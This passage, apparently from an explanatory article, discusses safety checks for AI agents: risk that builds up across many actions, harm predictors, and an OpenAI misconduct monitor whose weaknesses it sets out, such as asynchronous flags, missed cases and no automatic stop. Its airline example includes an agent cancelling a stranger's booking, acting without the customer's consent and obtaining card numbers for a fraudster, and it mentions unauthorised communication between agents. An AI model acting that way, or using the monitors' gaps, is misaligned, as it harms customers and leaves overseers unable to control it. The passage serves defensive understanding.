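Small risks can also accumulate. If ten actions each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.5 and the effects added up, the probability of a harm that started at 0.1% would reach about 13%, even though each increase was well below a threshold of 1. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check the risk of the whole sequence separately. Designers also have to define H, and Bengio and colleagues note that a definition good enough to withstand strong optimisation might by itself amount to solving the alignment problem.

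The argument doesn't cover misuse by people, honest errors caused by missing data, or the safety of an agent built around the predictor. The design is also incomplete, because the paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no algorithm. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this design, since their predictors were ordinary language models. Lu and Bengio treat a predictor with this design as one layer of protection, alongside limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks and human review.

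### Monitoring for misconduct

A monitor can instead look for signs that the agent is acting against its instructions. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly in consequential situations, such as when it deletes data or sends sensitive information. The table below shows what an ideal version of each kind of check would do.

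| What the agent does or is about to do | Success predictor | Harm predictor | Misconduct monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly that a fare rule blocks the refund | Low score | Allow | No flag |
| Frees a Friday seat by cancelling a stranger's booking | High score | Block | Flag |
| Changes the booking correctly, but without the customer's required yes | High score | Probably allow | Flag |
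| Obtains card numbers for a fraudster who asked for them | High score | Block | No flag, because the agent is following the user's instructions |

OpenAI's monitor runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result. An action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, so OpenAI describes a flag as a reason for review, not proof of misconduct. Depending on how a developer connects to the model, the system may be able to send an alert but not stop the agent automatically, or it may not run at all.

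People also have to understand what a monitor finds. According to Lu and Bengio, an OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication between agents in late May but didn't recognise the wider risk. The broader investigation began on July 19, after the attack on Hugging Face.

A flag raised a minute after the flight agent cancels a ticket may come too late to recover the seat. OpenAI advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. The airline could require that approval before any cancellation, regardless of the predicted chance of success.
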